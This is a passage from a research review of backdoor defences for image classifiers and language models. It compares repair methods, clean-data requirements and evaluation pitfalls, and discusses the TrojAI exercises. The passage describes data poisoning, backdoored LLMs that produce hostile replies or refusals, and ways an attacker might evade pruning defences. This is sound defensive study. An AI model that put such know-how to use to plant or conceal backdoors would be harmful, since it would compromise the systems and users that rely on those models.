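| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-Pruning removed the same share of neurons and cleared nearly every backdoor whatever the size of the clean set. Its accuracy loss fell from 3.79 points to 0.28 as the clean set grew, because more clean data lets the fine-tuning step restore more of the accuracy lost to pruning. If one paper tests Fine-Pruning with 1% clean data and another tests it with 5%, their reported accuracy losses could differ by 1.6 points because of the clean-set size alone.

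Fine-tuning followed a different pattern, reducing accuracy least when it had either very little data or all of it, and most with amounts in between. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so a larger set also meant more training steps. With 1% of the data, fine-tuning changed the models so little that it barely reduced accuracy and removed no backdoors. A small loss of accuracy with little data can therefore mean that the defence had no effect.

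These differences are as large as the ones papers use to rank methods. The researchers looked up the accuracy losses that well-known papers report for their own defences: 1.47 points for ANP with 1% clean data, 2.66 for NAD with 5%, up to 3.6 for Neural Cleanse with 10%, and 0.2 for Fine-Pruning with an unstated amount. Changing the budget of a single defence covers almost that whole range on models without a backdoor, so the published figures can't show which method reduces accuracy least.

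The result may not extend to other kinds of model. In a similar test on a language model with seven billion parameters, the drop in performance varied between 7.5 and 14.4 points and showed no trend as the clean set grew from 250 to 4,000 examples. That test used only one poisoned model and one twin, and two of the ten training runs were unstable, so it gives little evidence either way.

### Re-running defences with their default settings

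Abad and colleagues added their own experiments to their survey of 183 papers. They ran about 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four kinds of network. Nearly 2,800 experiments finished successfully, taking more than 170 days of computing time. Each defence kept the defaults in its published code and its own assumptions about what the defender has, so the experiments test how well published methods carry over to new settings, not how they compare when given equal data.

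Most of the defences transferred poorly to other datasets. On MNIST, NAD and a training-stage method called PDB kept accuracy at about 92–99% and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to roughly 10–18%. NAD also gave the best balance between accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-100, but its ASR there was still about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy collapsed after NAD and I-BAU were applied, and other methods either left the backdoor working or didn't finish in the time allowed.

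The one exception on ImageNet-1K was Meta-Sift, which selects clean images from a poisoned dataset. It kept accuracy between about 66% and 80% with an ASR of 1% or less. Yet on CIFAR-100, average accuracy after Meta-Sift was below 13%. Unsuitable default settings are a more likely cause than the difficulty of the images, since CIFAR-100 is the easier dataset.

Abad and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice, but say that using them probably made them underestimate what several defences can do. In their guidelines, they recommend that anyone who tunes a new defence put the same effort into tuning its rivals.

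The objection is stronger for accuracy than for ASR. A defender with clean images would notice that a repair had ruined the model's accuracy and would try other settings, so the worst accuracy figures probably exaggerate the loss in practice. The defender can't see the ASR and has no obvious way to tune it, so the default ASR is a better guide to how much of the backdoor would remain. A fairer test would tune every method's settings, but only on measurements that the defender could make. Abad and colleagues didn't do this, and BackdoorBench doesn't either, because it picks ANP's threshold by ASR.

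Abad and colleagues also ran the defences on unattacked models, as they advise others to do. On CIFAR-100, these models' average accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU, 55.3% after Trap and Replace, and 82.4% after BadExpert, a method that largely preserves accuracy. Poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the training data barely changed I-BAU's figure, which stayed between 38.2% and 40.2%. The settings may explain the size of the loss, but the loss barely depended on poisoning, which agrees with the result for I-BAU's never-poisoned twins.

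A single published score can also be unrepresentative. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. *TARE* reports a related problem with BackdoorBench's WaNet attack. In 3 of 11 training runs, the model only partly learned the backdoor, with an ASR between 37% and 75% before any defence was applied. Researchers who train only one model could therefore be testing a defence on a weak backdoor.

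How the poisoned model was trained can also decide whether a defence works. Fine-tuning with 5% clean data reduced the ASR of BadNets to an average of 1.5% in BackdoorBench, but only to 36.9% in the researchers' own setup, which used the same trigger, network and amount of clean data. One difference was that BackdoorBench trains the poisoned model for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, while the researchers had used 40 passes at 0.1. When they switched to BackdoorBench's recipe, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 2%, and four of the other five defences also removed the backdoor. The attacker controls this recipe in many of the scenarios that motivate the research, so a defender can't assume that a suspect model's backdoor will be easy to remove.

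### Classes that lose accuracy while the average improves

Clean accuracy is the only result a defender can check directly, but it averages over all classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the effect of repair on each class separately. They repaired models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB with six methods, three times each. In each repetition, every method received the same clean subset, 5% of the size of the training set.

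The clearest example of overall accuracy hiding a loss in individual classes is a repair of a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor. The repair method, D3, removes backdoors by pushing the model's weights away from their starting point. It cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, which would look like a complete success in most tables. In each of the three repetitions, however, at least one class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy.

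With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can hide it. The same thing happened with other methods. On a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor, ANP lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points but lowered accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52 points. On GTSRB, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points against the Input-Aware attack, while accuracy on the worst-hit class fell by 25.19 points. For a road-sign classifier, that could mean failing to recognise an additional quarter of the images of one sign.

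Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of its 100 classes will appear to lose accuracy even if nothing has changed on average. If the original and repaired models disagreed at random on 20% of the images in each class, the worst-hit class would typically appear to lose about 11 points. This could explain losses such as the 9.67 points for Fine-Pruning against the Input-Aware attack, but not losses of 25 or 52 points.

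A defender can't guard against the problem by watching only the attacker's target class, even if they know which one it is. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class never had the largest loss. Different methods also harmed different classes. Song and colleagues listed the worst-affected fifth of the classes for each method and compared the lists in pairs. Two lists typically shared only 22% of the classes that appeared on either.

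These repairs probably look better than a defender's would because of how they were selected. From the candidate versions of each repair, Song and colleagues chose the one with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, a limit that a defender couldn't apply. They did this to test whether repairs that look good by the usual measures can still harm individual classes. They also compared each model only with itself before the repair, so their results don't rule out that the same repair would harm the same classes in a model without a backdoor. Repairing a never-poisoned twin would show whether it does.

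A defender with a small clean set has little chance of noticing such losses. On CIFAR-100, 5% of the training data is 25 images per class. Even if the defender saves all 25 for testing and uses none in the repair, the standard error for one class at 70% accuracy is about 9 points. With a 1% budget, or five images per class, it is about 20 points, so a 25-point loss in a single class would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

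## Defences tested without a trusted clean dataset

A defender who needs no trusted clean images avoids the questions of how many are needed, where they came from and whether they contain the trigger. But Khaddaj and colleagues argued that such a defender must instead assume something about the attack, and each design below depends on its own assumption.

| Design | What the defender has | What must also be true |
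|---|---|---|
| Pruning from the weights | The model's weights | The backdoor sits in a few channels with unusually large weights |
| Splitting the training data | The whole poisoned training set and control of training | The network learns poisoned images differently from clean ones |
| Repair from traffic | The weights and the inputs that users send | Some of those inputs carry the trigger |
| Cleaning each input | A pretrained model from elsewhere | That model has no related backdoor and handles this kind of image well |

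These assumptions suit different defenders. Someone who downloads a model has its weights but not its training set, and someone who uses a model through a web service may only be able to clean the inputs. Some methods from earlier sections also belong in this section. Meta-Sift needs the training set, and FRED needs a generator trained on other pictures to synthesise its images.

### Pruning from the weights alone

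Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, describe CLP, which prunes a network without running a single image through it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A backdoor lets a small patch change the model's answer, so the channels that respond to the patch should have high constants. (A channel is the output of one of the network's filters.)

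Computing the exact constant is hard, but the weights give an upper limit. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, it is

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \le\ \|w_k^{(l)}\|\ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender can ignore it when comparing them. The procedure is:

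1. Merge each filter with the normalisation step that follows it, since both are linear.
2. Arrange each channel's weights as a matrix and compute $\sigma_k$, the most that this matrix can stretch an input.
3. Find the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these values within each layer.
4. Remove every channel with $\sigma_k>\mu+u\,s$.

The only setting is $u$, which was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The whole procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

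Zheng and colleagues compared CLP with four methods that use clean data, testing all five on the same backdoored ResNet-18 models. Those four had 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent and averaged over the seven attacks tested on each dataset.

| Defence | Clean data | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0 / 98.7 | 63.4 / 97.5 |
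| Fine-tuning | 1% | 92.5 / 36.1 | 58.9 / 55.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1% | 90.8 / 39.3 | 59.0 / 47.2 |
| NAD | 1% | 92.8 / 3.7 | 59.9 / 45.6 |
| ANP | 1% | 92.5 / 18.2 | 60.9 / 17.6 |
| CLP | None | 93.4 / 2.8 | 62.4 / 1.9 |

CLP had the best averages on both datasets, but its lead over ANP on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from one attack. ANP left an ASR of 86% against an all-to-all attack but averaged 6.9% against the other six. The published CIFAR-10 results for NAD and ANP are identical to two decimal places, in both accuracy and ASR, under three of the seven attacks. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the figures for at least one of these methods are unreliable. CLP's lead over fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning doesn't depend on those entries.

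CLP's threshold limits the damage to accuracy by capping how many channels it can remove. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean, so CLP can remove at most 10% of a layer's channels with $u=3$ and 3.8% with $u=5$. An attacker who controls training might evade CLP by spreading the backdoor evenly over more than a tenth of each layer's channels, or by penalising large weights during training. The seven attacks in the main experiments weren't designed to do either.

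Choosing $u$ is harder without data. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 for most networks, but they used 5 on Tiny ImageNet and found that about 9 was best for a VGG-16 network. A defender with no images at all can't check the pruned model's accuracy, so a few clean images would still be useful.

### Splitting the poisoned training set

A defender who has the training set can try to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones and train a new model on the clean part. Earlier methods of this kind, such as the one in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, start from ten trusted images per class.

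*Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Its method splits the data in two ways. The first uses open set recognition, which checks whether an input belongs to any class that a model can recognise. The method also uses the attacker's target label, which Shen and colleagues consider easier to obtain than clean images. If the target is "airplane", a network that can recognise only the other nine classes should classify a patched frog labelled "airplane" as a frog, but should assign a real airplane to none of them. The second split uses the training loss, which the paper's lay summary describes as a measure of how difficult each example is to learn. This split should help with clean-label attacks, where the picture and the label agree.

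Shen and colleagues report that BSD beats existing defences by over 20% in average defence effectiveness rating (DER). The usual definition of this rating is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1}{2}$$

where $\Delta\text{ASR}$ and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy, as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. If "20%" means 0.2 on this scale, it corresponds to 40 percentage points of ASR, accuracy or a mixture of the two.

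The rating combines the changes in ASR and accuracy, so different results can get the same score. A defence that halves an ASR of 100% without lowering accuracy scores 0.75, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely but lowers accuracy by 50 points. The formula also counts any gain in accuracy as zero. According to *TARE*, this hid gains in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for BackdoorBench's undertrained models. The headline figure for BSD is therefore evidence of a large improvement over the methods in its comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the backdoor remains.

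Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, take a different approach to splitting. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model that is good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, and uses it to find the poison. This relies on networks usually learning poisoned images more easily than clean ones. HARVEY scores each image by

$$L=C\,(1-p_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's label and $C$ is a constant. The method then works as follows:

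1. Train a model on the whole dataset for 20 passes. Put the half of the images with the lowest loss in a "suspect" set and the rest in a "clean" set.
2. Train a new model on the suspect images for ten passes, then make it unlearn the clean ones for one pass.
3. Use this model to divide the whole dataset again. An image is suspect if its loss is below $C/2$, meaning that the model gives its label a probability above 50%.
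4. Continue training the same model on the half of the suspect images with the lowest loss, and repeat the previous two steps. In the example shown, the split became stable after about ten rounds.
5. By then the model's suspect set also contains many clean images of the target class. Use the model from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary images, to recover them.
6. Train the final model on all the images judged clean.

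Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the attack success rate stayed below 2% in the worst case, with little loss of accuracy. They compared it only with four other training-stage methods that need no clean data, so these results can't show whether a trusted clean dataset would have helped.

Overall accuracy may also hide poor accuracy on the target class. The clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet poisoned every training image of that class, so a perfect split of poisoned from clean images would leave the final model with no examples of it. Losing one of 200 classes would lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

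Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, also strengthen the backdoor to find the poisoned images. Their method, MeCa, first picks out a few images whose predictions change easily under small perturbations, because poisoned images tend to be more stable. It makes the model unlearn these, trains it on the rest, and treats every image that the model then gets wrong as clean. Pu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of almost zero against eight attacks, three of them designed to evade defences. Instead of requiring clean data, MeCa assumes that the defender chooses the network and runs the training, and that the attacker can change the dataset but can't interfere with the training.

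These methods could also do harm when the data contains no poison. ABL, one of the four methods compared with HARVEY, destroyed 41 of 50 never-poisoned twins in *TARE*. HARVEY should do less damage because it discards suspect images instead of making the final model unlearn them. But it could still discard many of the easiest clean images, and a trainer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison would need to know how much that lowers accuracy.

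*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) splits the training data with the help of an outside model, CLIP, which serves as a weak but clean classifier. If an image's label is implausible according to CLIP, the image is probably mislabelled poison. To find clean-label poison, the defender looks for images on which the suspect model's predictions are unusually confident.

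### Repair from the inputs users send

To exploit a backdoor in a deployed model, the attacker has to send the model inputs that contain the trigger. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) uses those inputs to repair the model. The defender has 100 unlabelled images from users, ten of which contain the trigger, and doesn't know which ten.

The method, TTBD, first looks for triggered images:

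1. Take one image and prune the neurons that it activates most strongly, leaving out those that matter for the batch as a whole.
2. Count how many of the 100 predictions change. Pruning for a clean image mainly disturbs clean predictions, while pruning for a triggered image also breaks the backdoor, so more predictions change.
3. Restore the neurons, repeat this for every image, and keep the six with the highest counts.

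It then decides which neurons to remove permanently, using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team's result. Here the players are neurons. If $V(S)$ is the model's performance with only the neurons in $S$ active, the value of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a random ordering of the neurons and $S_\pi^i$ is the set that comes after $i$ in that ordering. TTBD estimates this from 40 orderings. It does so once for the backdoor, using the six detected images, and once for ordinary accuracy, using all 100 and taking the absolute value of each contribution. The model's own predictions serve as labels. TTBD prunes neurons that matter a lot for the backdoor and little for accuracy.

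Guan and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning and ANP on the same backdoored models, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | Data | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 / 88.2 | 89.9 / 85.4 | 54.3 / 99.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 5% clean | 92.5 / 66.1 | 89.9 / 83.1 | 50.9 / 87.0 |
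| ANP | 5% clean | 87.8 / 12.7 | Not applicable | 50.3 / 46.1 |
| TTBD | 100 mixed images | 89.7 / 2.3 | 87.6 / 2.6 | 50.1 / 2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, TTBD did better on average with 100 partly poisoned images than the clean-data methods did with 2,500 clean ones. All the methods were tested on the same models and attacks, but about ten of TTBD's images show the real trigger, which the clean-data methods never see. ANP, one of the clean-data methods, did slightly better than TTBD against the BadNets, WaNet and SSBA attacks on CIFAR-10 but much worse against Blended, SIG and LF.

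The repair can only begin after the attacker has used the backdoor several times. It still worked when five of 100 images contained the trigger, leaving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.8% on VGG19. When only 1% of inputs were poisoned, Guan and colleagues combined 20 batches and used a second detector. This left an ASR of 5.7%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%.

TTBD also always selects six images, even if none contains a trigger. Guan and colleagues didn't test it on an entirely clean batch, but they ran a similar test in which they replaced the detected images with randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points and the average ASR was still 65%. A defender who applied TTBD as a precaution, before any triggered images arrived, could therefore damage the model and leave the backdoor in place.

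### Cleaning each input with an outside model

Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, leave the suspect model unchanged. Their defender can't see its weights or training data and doesn't know which inputs are poisoned, so the method rebuilds every image before the model sees it:

1. An image-tagging model, RAM, extracts a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a more detailed numerical description.
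2. A simple transformation, such as blurring, damages any trigger and also some of the picture.
3. An image generator based on Stable Diffusion restores the lost detail. The blurred image guides the layout, while the tags and the numerical description guide the content.
4. The suspect model classifies the restored image.

The table gives averages over five attacks, in per cent, including robust accuracy (triggered images given their true label).

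| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5 → 86.3 | 99.9 → 1.2 | 85.0 |
| GTSRB | 98.1 → 90.8 | 99.8 → 2.4 | 85.8 |
| Imagenette | 86.0 → 83.7 | 89.9 → 3.2 | 82.6 |

On each dataset, SemPurify had the highest average robust accuracy of the six input-cleaning methods tested. SampDetox had a slightly lower attack success rate than SemPurify on CIFAR-10, at 0.9%, but its robust accuracy was only 74.5%.

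Clean accuracy fell most on road signs, by 7 points on average and by 16 against WaNet. Tags such as "sky" and "tower" do little to identify which of 43 signs is in the picture, and the generator may not restore the small details that distinguish them. A defender working with medical scans or another unusual kind of image might lose even more accuracy.

Most of the method's performance seems to come from the numerical description. Under the BadNets attack, accuracy on clean Imagenette pictures was 69% with tags alone and 83% with the description alone or with both. Adding the tags to the description helped against some attacks but lowered accuracy under WaNet from 82% to 77%. The benefit of the tags is uncertain because the main results for WaNet are about five points higher than in this test, although both are supposed to describe the full method.

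SemPurify needs no clean images from the suspect model's task, because Yu and colleagues use a ready-made restoration model and don't train it on the test datasets. They also assume that nobody has compromised the tagging model. But SemPurify's outside models were trained on large collections of pictures that the defender hasn't checked, so the defender has to trust whoever trained those models instead of a clean dataset.

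SemPurify has not been fairly compared with clean-data repair, because Yu and colleagues excluded methods that need clean data or access to the model. A repaired model runs at its normal speed, whereas SemPurify has to process every image while the model is in use. This takes half a second per image on a powerful graphics processor and uses 5.8 gigabytes of its memory.

### Language models repaired without a clean reference

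Defences for language models often rely on a second model. *CleanGen* (2024) replaces suspicious words with words from a reference model as the suspect model generates text. It assumes that the reference isn't compromised by the same triggers. The defence still worked when the reference had a backdoor from a different attack, but the paper didn't test it with the same backdoor in both models. That could happen if both developers trained on the same poisoned public data. The defence in *Plato's Form* (2026) learns to recognise backdoors from a collection of paired clean and backdoored models, and *Lethe* trains its own clean model on less than 10% of the training samples.

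Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, do without such a model. "Clean reference" here means a clean model, not clean data, and their method still uses a fair amount of clean data:

1. Draw 500 clean examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.
2. Make a poisoned copy of each by inserting an invented trigger and a bad response.
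3. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and another on the clean examples alone.
4. Subtract the second model's weights from the first's. Both started from the suspect model, so the original backdoor should largely cancel out, leaving the changes that come from learning a new one.
5. Repeat this six times, with different clean examples, triggers and responses.
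6. Score each channel in the model's MLP layers (the parts between its attention layers) by how much it changed and how consistently it changed across the six repeats.
7. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, 3% of them in a 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

The defender therefore trains 12 extra models and uses six sets of 500 clean examples, plus the final 200. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, in per cent, for two sizes of Llama 2 and two kinds of backdoor behaviour. CROW is a recent defence that makes a model's internal layers more consistent with one another.

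| Model and behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, hostile replies | 28.2 | 29.2 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| 7B, refusals | 82.0 | 82.7 | 45.6 | 51.4 | 6.7 |
| 13B, hostile replies | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| 13B, refusals | 87.7 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 26.5 |

All the methods are tested on the same models and attacks, but Li and Kim's own method uses more clean data. They describe the comparison as fair because every method fine-tunes on the same 200 examples, though theirs had already used up to 3,000 others to find the channels. Nobody has tested whether the other methods would match it if given 3,200 examples.

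The learning rate also affects the comparison. Li and Kim used standard rates for every method, and CROW did much worse than it had at its original, much higher rate. At that higher rate, plain fine-tuning on the same data also reduced the ASR substantially. The table therefore probably understates what a defender could do with 200 clean examples and a higher learning rate, though the model's answers might get worse.

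The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does have to guess the attacker's aim. In the hostile-reply tests, the invented responses were insults, much like the real backdoor's. Channels identified this way also worked against four other attacks that produced hostile replies, leaving an ASR of at most 5%. When Li and Kim used the same channels against a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, the ASR only fell from 99% to 84%. It fell to 7.5% when the invented responses were also refusals. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim would therefore have to repeat the procedure for each kind of behaviour they could think of, and would still miss backdoors that produce other kinds.

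## Whether defenders outside the laboratory have such data

A defender who doesn't use trusted clean images has to trust something else, such as an outside model or a guess about the attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to get clean images, which researchers disagree about.

### Test data that users already have

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case that defenders already have clean data. Its method, SEAM, first trains the suspect model on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, to remove both its ability to do its normal task and any backdoor. SEAM then trains the model on correctly labelled clean images, which should restore that ability but not the backdoor.

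Zhu and colleagues argue that people who adopt a model want to check that it works, so they tend to have clean test data already. Users of public models can often download a public benchmark released by a trusted organisation. ImageNet comes with MD5 fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If a downloaded file's code matches the published one, almost certainly nobody has altered the file since its release. A user could therefore repair a model with ImageNet images even if an attacker had tampered with the model's training.

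This argument is plausible, but a test set for checking accuracy can be quite small. If a model is about 90% accurate, 225 images are enough to measure its accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points, however many classes it has. With ten classes, that is about 22 images per class, which is enough for some repair methods, but with 1,000 classes, most would have no image.

On MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report good results with recovery data equal to 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). A user can get that many images from a public benchmark, but probably not from their own acceptance test. They also report that 0.1% was enough for models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors.

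A fingerprint can show that a file is the one the publisher released, but not that its images are free of triggers or resemble the suspect model's training data. ImageNet suits an ImageNet classifier, but not a road-sign classifier or a model that sorts medical scans.

Zhu and colleagues state that they assume the clean data has the same distribution as the data the model is meant to handle. They argue that anyone who builds a model needs the same assumption about their training data. That is true, but a builder can choose training data to suit the model's purpose, while someone who downloads the model has to accept the builder's choice. The downloader's test images may suit their own needs and still differ from the model's training data. The examples mainly show that defenders have test data, and give less support to the claim that this data has the right distribution.

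### Training data that nobody can vouch for

In the Meta-Sift paper, Zeng and colleagues accept that a defender with a trusted source could easily obtain a small clean dataset, but many teams now get all their data from sources they don't control. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A team that trains this way has no trusted portion to set aside. Zeng and colleagues add that researchers have rarely discussed whether the clean-data assumption is valid.

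In their survey, Abad and colleagues give the example of a defender who trains on public data from an untrusted source, such as the data-sharing site Kaggle. Their standard assumption is that this defender also has a trusted dataset, but their description doesn't explain where someone who relies on untrusted data would get one.

Both arguments can be right, because Zhu and colleagues have in mind someone who receives a finished model, and Zeng and colleagues have in mind someone who trains one. The second argument is limited, though, because many defences need only a few hundred images. A team with the resources to train CLIP on 400 million pairs could surely photograph 500 objects itself.

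Those photographs would almost certainly be free of triggers, but they would not come from the same distribution as the scraped data. Repairing a model with images from outside sources often lowered its accuracy, and with some methods the backdoor remained. The team therefore has to choose between scraped data that may be poisoned and clean data that may not match it. Standard experiments avoid this choice by giving the defender clean data from the same distribution as the training data.

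### Four defenders and the five properties

The table applies the five properties of a clean dataset to four kinds of defender. The entries follow from each defender's situation, not from observations of real organisations.

| Defender | No triggers | Correct labels | Same distribution as the training data | Every class | Not used to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that outsourced training but owns its data | Yes, if its original data was clean | As good as the firm's own labels | Yes | Yes | Only if the firm held images back |
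| User of a downloaded model with unpublished training data | Very likely for new images | Yes, if the user labels carefully | Unknown | Possible, with effort | Yes for new images, unknown for public ones |
| Team training on scraped data | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes, for a random sample | Usually | Yes, if the team held images back |
| Host scanning many uploaded models | Very likely for its own collection | Only where its labels fit the model's classes | Unlikely for most models | Unlikely for most models | Unknown for public images |

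The firm is the only one of the four that can be fairly sure of all five properties. It needs to set some images aside before sending the rest to the company that trains the model. As in the original Fine-Pruning scenario, it is short of computing power rather than data, so it isn't limited to the small clean datasets used in most experiments.

Even this firm should store the clean images separately. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that employees with legitimate access can poison datasets. An employee who could change both the training set and the clean images could put the same trigger in both.

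Reese and colleagues say that users of downloaded models can often see little or none of the training data, let alone control it. A user can roughly check whether their own images match that data by comparing the model's accuracy on them with the accuracy its developer reports. A large gap suggests that the data doesn't match or that the developer's figure is wrong. Similar figures are encouraging but don't prove a match, since a model can be equally accurate on two different sets of images. The user might also find sample images published alongside the model, but these are only as trustworthy as whoever uploaded them, and an attacker could include a few with triggers.

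Reese and colleagues also describe an attacker who downloads a well-known model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning it, and uploads the result under a similar name. A user who recognises which model was copied can download the original instead, or compare the two sets of weights, as OrthoPurify does. In this case, knowing where the model came from may be more useful than having 500 clean images.

The third defender, the team training on scraped data, can get the right distribution by taking a random sample, but that sample may include poison. How likely this is depends on how much poison the attack needs. Reese and colleagues cite experiments on the first stage of training language models, in which poisoning 0.1% of the data had lasting effects for three of four attack aims. For the simplest aim, making the model produce useless output, 0.001% was enough. A random sample of 500 documents has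 about a 61% chance of being entirely clean if 0.1% of the data is poisoned, and a 99.5% chance if 0.001% is. A team facing the 0.001% attack could therefore get a small clean sample by luck, although it wouldn't know which attack it faced.

Malware classifiers, for example, learn from large collections of files gathered in the wild. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) present a method for repairing these classifiers after training. It requires clean data equal to 1% of the training data, which they call a practical assumption. One of their datasets contains 800,000 Windows programs, so 1% could mean as many as 8,000 files, each correctly labelled as harmful or harmless.

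Nguyen and colleagues consider two ways to get these files. One is to reuse part of the training data, which in their tests reduced the ASR to as little as 3%. But some of the attacks they study poison about 0.5% of the training set without changing any labels. A random sample of 8,000 files would then include about 40 that carry the trigger and are labelled "benign", so the defender would have to filter them out or rely on the repair working despite them.

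The other way is to collect more malware, which improved the results further. New files are less likely to contain the same poison, but malware changes over time, so they may differ from the classifier's training files. The method still worked with only four malicious files for every 100 harmless ones, which helps a defender who has plenty of harmless software and little malware.

A model host has the hardest time getting suitable clean data because it receives models for many different tasks. Clean everyday photographs are of little use for checking a road-sign classifier and of no use for checking a malware detector. Building a separate labelled set for every upload would be impractical, and many uploaders don't describe their training data well enough for the host to try.

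Methods that inspect only the weights, such as CLP, suit a host better. Unlike a single user, a host also has many models to compare. Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights worked best on smaller models when the defender had other models for reference, and was much less effective on large models. A host can also reject or flag a suspicious upload instead of repairing it, so it may not need data to restore accuracy.

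### What official exercises gave defenders

Public competitions show what their organisers thought a defender should have. The largest was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The testing team built 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors. Competitors submitted programs that had to detect or remove backdoors in unseen models.

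The programme assumed that a buyer had to check, on delivery, a model that another organisation had trained. Yet its early rounds gave competitors almost ideal clean data. The models in the first round, documented in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, classified invented traffic signs pasted onto pictures of roads. Each model came with 100 example images from each of its five classes. The second round, documented in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, used models with 5 to 25 classes and supplied 10 or 20 images per class. In both rounds, the images were not in the training set but came from the same distribution.

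| Exercise | Example data given to the defender | Relation to the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, June 2020 | 100 images per class | Same distribution, different images |
| TrojAI, August 2020 | 10 or 20 images per class | Same distribution, different images |
| TrojAI, April 2024, language models | Clean text for some models at most | Exact training data withheld |
| TrojAI, October 2024, language models | None during the repair | Training dataset named and public |
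| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | The GTSRB training images | The training data itself |

Because a program generated the pictures, the labels should also be correct. A real buyer who cannot see the training data would have no obvious way to get even ten new images per class from exactly the same source. Competitors in the second round could have made more images, since each released model came with pictures of its signs, and the road scenes came from named research datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes.

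They also had 1,000 models that NIST released in the first round, each labelled as clean or backdoored, which is an even less realistic resource. A team could train a detector on these models and then apply it to hidden ones built in the same way. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers later released fewer models, in some cases one clean and one poisoned, to encourage methods that would work more generally.

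The language-model rounds released less data. For the April 2024 round, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists only two released models, both with backdoors, and says the exact fine-tuning data is withheld. It lists a file of clean example text with the qualification "if it exists". For examples of clean models, it directs competitors to Hugging Face, although a disguised upload on Hugging Face is one of the threats the programme considered. The advice is reasonable if competitors download from the original developer's account, but they then have to trust the developer.

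This round allowed 30 minutes of computing per model. At that rate, scanning 100,000 uploads would take one machine more than five years, so computing time could limit a host's scanning as much as a shortage of data.

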